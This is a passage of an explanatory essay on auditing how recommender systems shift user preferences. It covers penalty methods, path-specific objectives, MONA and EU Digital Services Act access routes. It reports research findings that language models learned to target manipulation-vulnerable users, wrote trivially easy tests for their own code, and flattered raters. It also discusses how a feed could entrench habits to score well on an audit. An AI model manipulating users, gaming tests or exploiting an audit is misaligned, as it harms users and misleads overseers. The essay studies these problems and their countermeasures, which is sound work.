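Carroll and colleagues needed to know users' true preferences to check their method, so they simulated the users. They adapted a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. They also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could do better by pushing people towards those tastes.

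The study compared recommenders that maximise immediate engagement with ones that use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise engagement over a whole sequence of slates. The table shows the average value of users' picks, as judged by each set of preferences. Rounding explains small differences in the sums.

| Valued by | Immediate, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Immediate, with penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
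| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender achieved the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value under their initial preferences. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

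The higher sum is weak evidence that the penalised system is better for people, because the system was trained to maximise that sum. It does show that a recommender can learn to stay near a baseline and still engage its users.

These figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. A real company would have to rely on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run recommender on that model, the penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52.

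Their paper dates from July 2022, and there seems to be no published test of the penalty on real users. Later work has mostly built on the underlying idea. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between models of preference change taken from the literature and models learned from data, with the 2022 method as an example of the second kind. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) accounts for changing preferences in a recommendation policy that trades off engagement against exposure to harmful content. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers whole populations rather than single users.

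### What restoration data could add

Nobody has published a combination of this method with option restoration, so the uses below are suggestions without a test behind them.

The most direct use of audit results is to check the learned model. Logs from ordinary feeds contain few cases in which an option disappears for a year and then comes back, so a model trained on them has little evidence for predicting what would happen. The company could record the model's prediction before a randomised restoration and compare it with the result. Suppose the model predicts that restored readers' interest in long reports will rise from 28 to 38 on the 100-point menu score within two months, and the audit finds 34. The model then overestimates how easily people recover, and training based on it will penalise narrow feeds too little.

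The simulation gives some reason to expect errors of this kind. The learned model estimated that users' picks under the unpenalised long-run recommender were worth 2.05 by their natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it greatly overestimated the value of the system that shifted people most.

An audit could also test whether a random feed is a good stand-in for having no recommender. A random feed reflects the catalogue, so if the app publishes 50 short items for every long report, the reader will see almost only short items. People may also come to like whatever they see. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), this was enough to make preferences drift even when the recommender picked at random. The auditor could therefore add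 a random-feed group and compare it with the never-exposed group. If the never-exposed group averages 40, the random-feed group 33 and the narrow-feed group 28, the narrow-feed group has shifted 12 points relative to the never-exposed group but only 5 relative to the random-feed group.

Finally, restoration would show how long a shift lasts after the feed changes. If a 12-point shift fades exponentially with a time constant of eight weeks, it adds up to 12 × 8 = 96 point-weeks of altered preference after the restoration. With a time constant of 40 weeks, the total is 480. A penalty that counts only the time spent with the feed would be the same in both cases.

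### How a penalty can reward entrenchment

A company could also use the audit to decide which preference shifts to penalise. Since reversion suggests adaptation, it might penalise only the shifts that revert. The recommender could then lower its penalty either by shifting people less or by making the shifts harder to undo.

Suppose that three feeds each lower interest in long reports by 12 points.

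| Feed | Penalty if only the part that reverts counts | Penalty if only the part that persists counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops long reports, and readers adapt | 12 | 0 |
| Drops long reports and gets readers to sign up for celebrity alerts, which keep drawing them back to short items | 3 | 9 |
| Lets readers try both kinds for months, then follows their informed choice of short items | 3 | 9 |

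Penalising reversion rewards the feed for sending the celebrity alerts, even if its designers don't intend this, because training favours whatever scores well. The longer the feed has to form habits, the better it will score.

Penalising persistence has the opposite fault. Habit and learning can look the same in an audit, so the feed that helped readers learn what they like gets the same penalty as the one that trapped them. The first feed gets no penalty, and could keep its readers in the position of Elster's fox indefinitely, provided they would recover if the long reports were restored. Counting both parts gives every feed a penalty of 12, so the audit no longer affects the choice.

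Similar problems arose earlier in research on side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents in small grid worlds that lose points for changing their surroundings. When change is measured from the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because the eaten dish would count as a change. A recommender penalised whenever users' preferences moved away from their initial ones might likewise try to stop a new parent from becoming interested in childcare.

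A different problem arises when the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, because the agent can then lower its penalty by undoing its own good effects. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt takes the vase off, collects the reward, then puts it back so that it breaks, as it would have without the agent. A news app penalised this way could gain by undoing something useful that its readers had learned.

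Krakovna and colleagues also tested a measure that penalises only irreversible changes, much like a penalty on persistent preference shifts. It gives the maximum penalty for the first irreversible change, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases receives the same penalty as an agent that breaks one.

### Penalising the foreclosure itself

One reply is to leave reversion out of the penalty and charge the recommender for closing options. Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure, relative reachability, suggests how. It averages the loss of reachability over all states of the world:

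d = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

R(sₜ; s) is how easily the agent can get from its current state sₜ to state s, and R(s′; s) is how easily it could get there from the baseline state s′. The sum runs over all states in S. Because of the max, making some states easier to reach doesn't cancel out making others harder to reach.

For the news app, the states would be kinds of article, and reachability would be the reader's best chance of bringing each kind into her feed. Suppose these chances are 0.9 for short items, 0.8 for explainers and 0.6 for long reports with a reference feed, and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 with the narrow feed. The penalty is the average loss, (0 + 0 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.17. Better access to short items does not reduce it.

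The measure ignores whether the reader still wants long reports, so entrenching her new taste would not lower the penalty. It also doesn't penalise learning. But every ranking must hide most items, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference feed. A company could also satisfy the measure with options that people can reach but never notice, like the foreign news that most students in Beijing ignored when they were given access and nothing more. Requiring some exposure would help. A feed could still change tastes without closing off any options, for example by promoting short items with flattering descriptions.

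Another option is to penalise the difference between the still-exposed and never-exposed groups, and use the restoration only for diagnosis. A feed can't reduce that difference by making it permanent. The penalty would still apply to changes that come from learning, so the company would need some way to exempt those that readers endorse after trying both kinds of article.

The simplest safeguard is to keep audit data out of training. The auditor would test the finished feed, and the recommender would never receive a score that depended on the result. This weakens the incentive but may not remove it. A company that audits ten versions of its feed and launches the one with the best result is still selecting for good audit results, which entrenchment can produce. Auditors could counter this by changing the menus and the timing, and by reporting all three group averages instead of a single score.

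A penalty based on average results can also miss manipulation of a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In an audit with 400 people per group, 2% is eight people. If a feed moved each of them by 12 points, the group average would move by 0.24 points, far too little to detect.

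### Removing the incentive to change users

A penalty counteracts the recommender's incentive to shift preferences but doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues try to remove it. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it. Users' preferences are a typical case.

Their path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The designers score an action by letting the rest of the world respond to it while holding the delicate part at the values it would have had anyway. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing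 by pushing and takes the long way round for 1 point. It still takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason, because it can respond to such changes even though it has no reason to cause them. An agent penalised for departing from a baseline might try to prevent them.

The designers need an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to get one: simulate a policy the designers trust, apply a rule for how preferences usually develop, or freeze preferences where they are now. If the trusted policy were a random feed, the news reader's preferences would be 5 for short items and 6 for long reports. With the same picks as before, the narrow feed would score 60 and the mixed feed 66. The 84 points from her altered taste would not count, whereas under a penalty they still count in part.

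They tested the idea on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and still let the recommender build loyalty through good service. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which changed these users whether or not the recommender benefited.

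Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that effects nobody aimed for are unlikely to be harmful. They regard stability as an empirical matter that is hard to prove. A restoration audit could help by measuring how far people's preferences shift with a feed that has no incentive to shift them, and whether those preferences revert. It could not supply the objective itself, because experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, so designers have to rely on a simulation.

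The approach also requires designers to decide which parts of a user's mind and behaviour count as delicate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes such methods as hiding incentives from a system by giving it a deliberately inaccurate causal model, and notes that the correct causal diagram for a real training set-up can be unclear.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later applied similar thinking to language models. The method trains an agent one step at a time, with a reward that combines the step's immediate result with an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will prove, and excludes what actually happens later. The agent therefore gains nothing from a plan whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee. In one test, ordinary training taught a model to write trivially easy tests for its own code, and MONA prevented this. The paper also reports that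 such multi-step tricks can return if the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes. This supports keeping audit results out of training, since an audit result is an outcome of the feed's earlier choices.

MONA can't fix problems that arise in a single step. The MONA paper's example is sycophancy, which matters for assistants because one flattering answer can win approval by itself. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of one of the experiments, names content recommendation as a suitable future application. It identifies the main difficulty as constructing approval that reflects real value to users instead of engagement.

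### Whose preferences should count

All these methods compare users with some baseline, and the choice of baseline needs a justification. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change the preferences by which people judge it. It uses a standard model of sequential decisions, except that the person's reward function, which represents how good she finds each outcome, can change over time and in response to the AI's actions.

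In the paper's main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first he rates this at −100, but once it has turned him into a believer, he rates each further exposure at +100. His ratings add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so an AI that maximises this total will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. The same mathematics could describe a change that most people would welcome, so it can't settle whether the influence is acceptable.

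The paper compares eight answers to the question of which preferences an AI should satisfy.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change them, as with Bob. |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections carry no weight. |
| Those she has at the start | The AI may lock her into them. |
| Those she would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping her to improve on them, and some influence can still pay. |
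| Those she has at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | The AI may be able to do very little. |
| Those she has now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the AI is less capable. |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it. |
| All of them, with none preferring that the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes. |

The fourth row covers the natural-shift baseline from 2022 and path-specific objectives. These approaches are poorly suited to systems such as a tutor or a therapy app, whose purpose is to help people change in ways they wouldn't manage alone.

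The last row is the paper's own cautious proposal. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The AI then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy outscores by every set. Suppose inaction in the news app means a random feed, from which the reader picks nine short items and three long reports a week. By her initial preferences (4 and 7), the random feed is worth 57, the mixed feed 66 and the narrow feed 48, so the narrow feed fails. By the preferences the narrow feed would give her (7 and 2), the random feed is worth 69 and the mixed feed only 54, so the mixed feed also fails, and only the random feed passes.

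Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper concludes that all eight notions of alignment it compares either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Restoration data can't resolve this. If the reader's preference for short items disappears when long reports return, that is a reason to give the 7 and 2 less weight, but someone would still have to decide how much less.

Kanwal and Tran respond by limiting influence instead of penalising it. Their "bounded influence" rule caps how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in total and in any single step. A large enough gain in engagement can outweigh a penalty, but it doesn't let a recommender exceed a limit. The rule also measures the distance between the preferences themselves, so it would detect the loss that the 2022 formula misses. One of the distance measures they suggest adds up the absolute differences.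 Relative to the random feed, the narrow feed moves the reader by |7 − 5| + |2 − 6| = 6, and the mixed feed by |5 − 5| + |7 − 6| = 1. A total limit of 3 would rule out the narrow feed however engaging it was.

Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments, and they leave the size of the budget and the choice of baseline open. Learning would use up the budget as quickly as adaptation does. They suggest that the baseline should depend on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. For a news app, it might be a good editor, and an auditor could measure this baseline by giving a random group of readers an editor's selection instead of the feed.

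## Who can run such an audit, and under what rules

An auditor has to reopen an option for some people and not for others, and so needs a way to change what users see. The news company can do this easily because it controls the ranking. Outsiders have to rely on the settings a platform offers or alter the page on a participant's screen. Researchers who receive company data may see a great deal but usually can't change anything.

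### Three routes

A company can restore one option without changing the rest of the feed. It can do this for hundreds of thousands of people, as Spotify did with its podcast shelf, without relying on them to remember a setting. It can also withhold a new feature from a random group from launch day, so that the group is never exposed to it. But the company also chooses the question and can keep unwelcome results private. Google acted on its finding that bad ads teach people to ignore ads, but it was losing money from that change in its users. A news app would have no such financial reason to act if its readers had come to want whatever is cheapest to supply.

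Outsiders can publish whatever they find. The X experiment combined a setting with a browser extension and needed no help from the company. But a setting changes many things at once, and participants can ignore their instructions. When fewer people comply, the auditor needs a larger sample. Suppose restoration raises interest in long reports by 6 points on the 100-point menu score, which has a standard deviation of 30, among people who actually get it. If everyone complies, the auditor needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only 40% of the restored group keep the setting on, the average gain falls to 2.4 points and the auditor needs about 2,450 per group.

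Outsiders may also miss changes to the system, such as an update that starts promoting long reports to the still-exposed group halfway through the test. Like Meta's emergency election measures in 2020, such an update would distort the comparison. A browser extension that logs what people see could reveal it, but extensions mostly work on desktop and many people read the news on their phones.

In the third route, researchers get data from the company. Sometimes the company also agrees to run an experiment, as Meta did in 2020 and OpenAI did for the 28-day ChatGPT trial. An experiment gives researchers some of the company's control over the product, but they depend on its goodwill. A legal right to data makes them more independent, but it covers only what the company has already recorded.

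| | Company alone | Outsiders | Researchers with company data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can see | Full logs and ranking scores | Participants' screens and survey answers | Whatever the company hands over |
| Can change | Any part of the feed | Available settings, or the page on a participant's screen | Nothing, unless the company agrees |
| Sample size | Up to millions | Usually hundreds or thousands | Up to every user in the records |
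| Compliance | High, because the company sets the feed | Depends on the participants | High in a joint experiment; records involve no assignment |
| Independence | Low | High | Greater under a legal right than by agreement |
| Changes to the system | Staff can check | Easy to miss without a log | Visible if the company supplies its change records |

### What the Digital Services Act provides

The main law on such access in Europe is the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act. Its heaviest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A typical news app has far fewer users. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a legal overview updated in October 2026, lists these very large services' duties, four of which matter for an audit.

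**A feed without profiling.** Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to offer "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests. Of the four duties, only this one lets an outsider run a restoration test, because researchers can recruit users and pay a random half of them to switch. The test is crude because Article 38 does not require the unprofiled feed to contain what the profiled one had dropped, so the auditor has to check whether it does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) wants platforms to present the options equally and to limit the personal data they collect while the unprofiled one is active. A platform that follows this advice may have less data on the restored group, which gives the auditor another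 reason to keep a separate log.

**Risk assessment.** Very large services must look for systemic risks in their design and algorithms, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A company could run a restoration test as part of this work, but it doesn't have to, because it can assess the risks by observation. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that the published reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

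A weak assessment can still lead to a change in the feed. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act, partly because it had not properly assessed how its "For You" feed draws people into ever more of the same content. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called it the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer and to stop relying on viewing time. TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before any final decision. If TikTok did have to change the feed, researchers could learn about reversion only if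 some users, preferably chosen at random, got the new version later than others.

**Independent audits.** Unlike option-restoration audits, the audits that the Act requires check whether a company complies with the Act. For example, the consultancy FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after rejecting its reasons for not verifying ages across the site. Such an auditor could review a restoration test that a company had already run, but the audit duty provides for observation.

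**Data access.** Under Article 40, researchers vetted by national regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists examples, including what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which try out versions of a feature on different users. Companies should also supply documentation such as records of changes. These materials could establish which options a feed had closed off, and an old A/B test might even have restored some of them for some users. But the right covers only data the company holds, so researchers can't use it to make the company run a new experiment.

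### Getting the data in practice

The application process opened on October 28, 2025, and has been slow. One research team applied for TikTok data that day and waited until February 19, 2026, for an answer. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

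Auditors may also face disputes about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the Act leaves "data" undefined and that companies narrow it to aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. Such datasets would be little use for an audit that has to follow the same people through the loss and restoration of an option.

Researchers have a separate right to public data, and enforcement of that right is further along. The Commission fined X partly for obstructing such access, including by banning scraping (the automated collection of posts), as Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains. A Berlin court also confirmed that researchers can sue for public data in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. Public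 posts can show that long reports still exist on a platform, but to learn whether the reports reached a particular reader, an auditor needs that reader's feed, which isn't public.

### A court-ordered restoration in the Netherlands

Facebook and Instagram offered chronological feeds in 2025, but a user who chose one got the profiled feed back after closing the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this, and on October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the Act. It ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when they move between sections of the apps or restart them, and to make the option easy to reach. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

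Meta says it made the changes on January 6, 2026. On March 10, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped its objections to the finding itself in that appeal, though it planned to contest it in separate proceedings. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users could return to the version that the rest of the EU has. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act at all.

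An auditor can treat the order as a restoration of access for a whole country. Simply comparing Dutch users with Belgian ones would probably reveal little, because the number of people who use the option is unknown. Fabbri leaves open whether users will take it up, and in 2025 the Commission was looking for outside experts to study how often people use such controls. If 5% of Dutch users switched and their interest in long reports rose by 6 points, the national average would rise by only 0.3 points.

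A better study would pay a random half of a Dutch sample to switch to the unprofiled version. The order makes this much easier because the setting now stays on. Participants who had to choose it again at every session would often forget. Some people might still switch back for reasons unrelated to the posts. Bits of Freedom complained that the unprofiled version lacked important functions, but the appeal court did not rule on that complaint because the group had attached no claim to it.

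The delayed rollout may also have produced a comparison group. Meta said that about 4% of users would not see the changes until mid-March because of technical problems. Researchers could compare those users with everyone else over roughly ten weeks if the delay fell on users at random, but the comparison would be much weaker if it fell mostly on people with old phones. Vetted researchers could ask Meta for data on which users were delayed.

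### Feeds for minors

Some laws change the default feed for young people instead of offering a choice. In 2024, New York and California each passed a law that restricts personalised feeds for under-18s unless a parent consents, and the industry has challenged California's in court. Where such a law applies, researchers could compare people just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays to see what happens when personalisation begins. To study restoration, they would need to follow teenagers who lose a personalised feed when the law takes effect, ideally alongside similar teenagers in another state. Comparing teenagers by whether their parents consented would be unreliable, because the two groups of families probably differ in other ways.

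In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that platforms adapt their recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). In September 2026, it proposed the KIDS Act, a further law on children's online safety.

### Whether the rules reach AI assistants

The Digital Services Act has no separate category for large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). But on August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and the Act's heavier duties will apply to it from January 2027. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). How far the duties cover ordinary conversation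 is unsettled, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. This question matters for an audit of people who have turned from friends to a chatbot, because those conversations rarely need a web search.

What a feed without profiling would mean for an assistant is also unclear. Switching off its memory may come closest, but an assistant without memory can still leave out the hospital investigation. Data access looks more promising. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, filed one of the first requests under the new rules, for data on AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the group is investigating whether these answers displace clicks to news sites, which is the kind of foreclosure an audit of assistants would look for.

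The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its size, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. If it passes, a restoration test could provide evidence in a dispute over whether an interface manipulates people.

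Outside researchers can audit assistants without waiting for these laws, because they often have more control over an assistant than over a feed. Many AI companies let developers build on their models, so an auditor can set up several versions of an assistant and randomly assign people to them. An auditor who uses a downloadable model can also be sure that nobody changes it during the test. The results may not carry over fully to the commercial product, which has its own instructions and memory and which people may have used for years.

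### Who has never used it

As a system spreads, it gets harder to randomly assign people to a never-exposed group. ChatGPT's search users alone equal about a third of the EU's population, and the people who still avoid it probably differ from those who use it. The best time to form such a group is when a product launches, because the auditor can offer to pay prospective users to wait. Going a year without a useful assistant may be a sacrifice, so the wait should be no longer than the test needs.

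People who never use a system can still be influenced by people who do. Suppose that conversations with users of the news app lower the never-exposed group's average interest in long reports from 40 to 37, while the still-exposed and restored groups average 28 and 34 as before. The reversion ratio rises from 6/12 (0.5) to 6/9 (0.67), although restoration had the same effect. Recruiting never-exposed people from places where few others use the app would reduce this error.

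### Consent, and the harm a test can do

An experiment with all three groups has to let the system shift people's preferences before testing whether they shift back. Some participants in the X experiment may still be following activists they found during it. An auditor could at least show people afterwards what they had accumulated and offer to remove it. Working with people whose feeds have already narrowed avoids causing a new shift, but the still-exposed group then has to keep the narrow feed during the test. Its members should get the restoration afterwards.

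Fully informed consent could bias the results, because people who know that the auditor is looking for a revived interest in long reports may read a few to be helpful. The consent form could instead say that the feed may change in one of several ways and that the researchers will explain why at the end, when anyone can withdraw their data. To measure the effect of this secrecy, the auditor could tell a random tenth of participants everything at the start and compare their results with the others'.

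Companies often test changes on users who have agreed only to general terms of service. In 2012, Facebook reduced the emotional content in the feeds of almost 700,000 people on that basis, and the results caused an outcry when they appeared two years later. An audit that studies how people are influenced without their knowledge has particular reason to ask for specific consent. If the audit uses a browser extension, it can also record posts by a participant's friends, who have not consented.

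An audit should not restore some options. In its TikTok case, the European Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to content on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). If a feed has stopped showing weight-loss videos to someone recovering from an eating disorder, restoring them to test whether she still wants them could cause serious harm. Broad restorations carry a similar risk, as the rise in untrustworthy content in Facebook's chronological feed showed. The auditor should therefore choose the restored items individually and let participants block a subject at any time without giving a reason. Participants who block a subject should still be analysed as part of the restored group.
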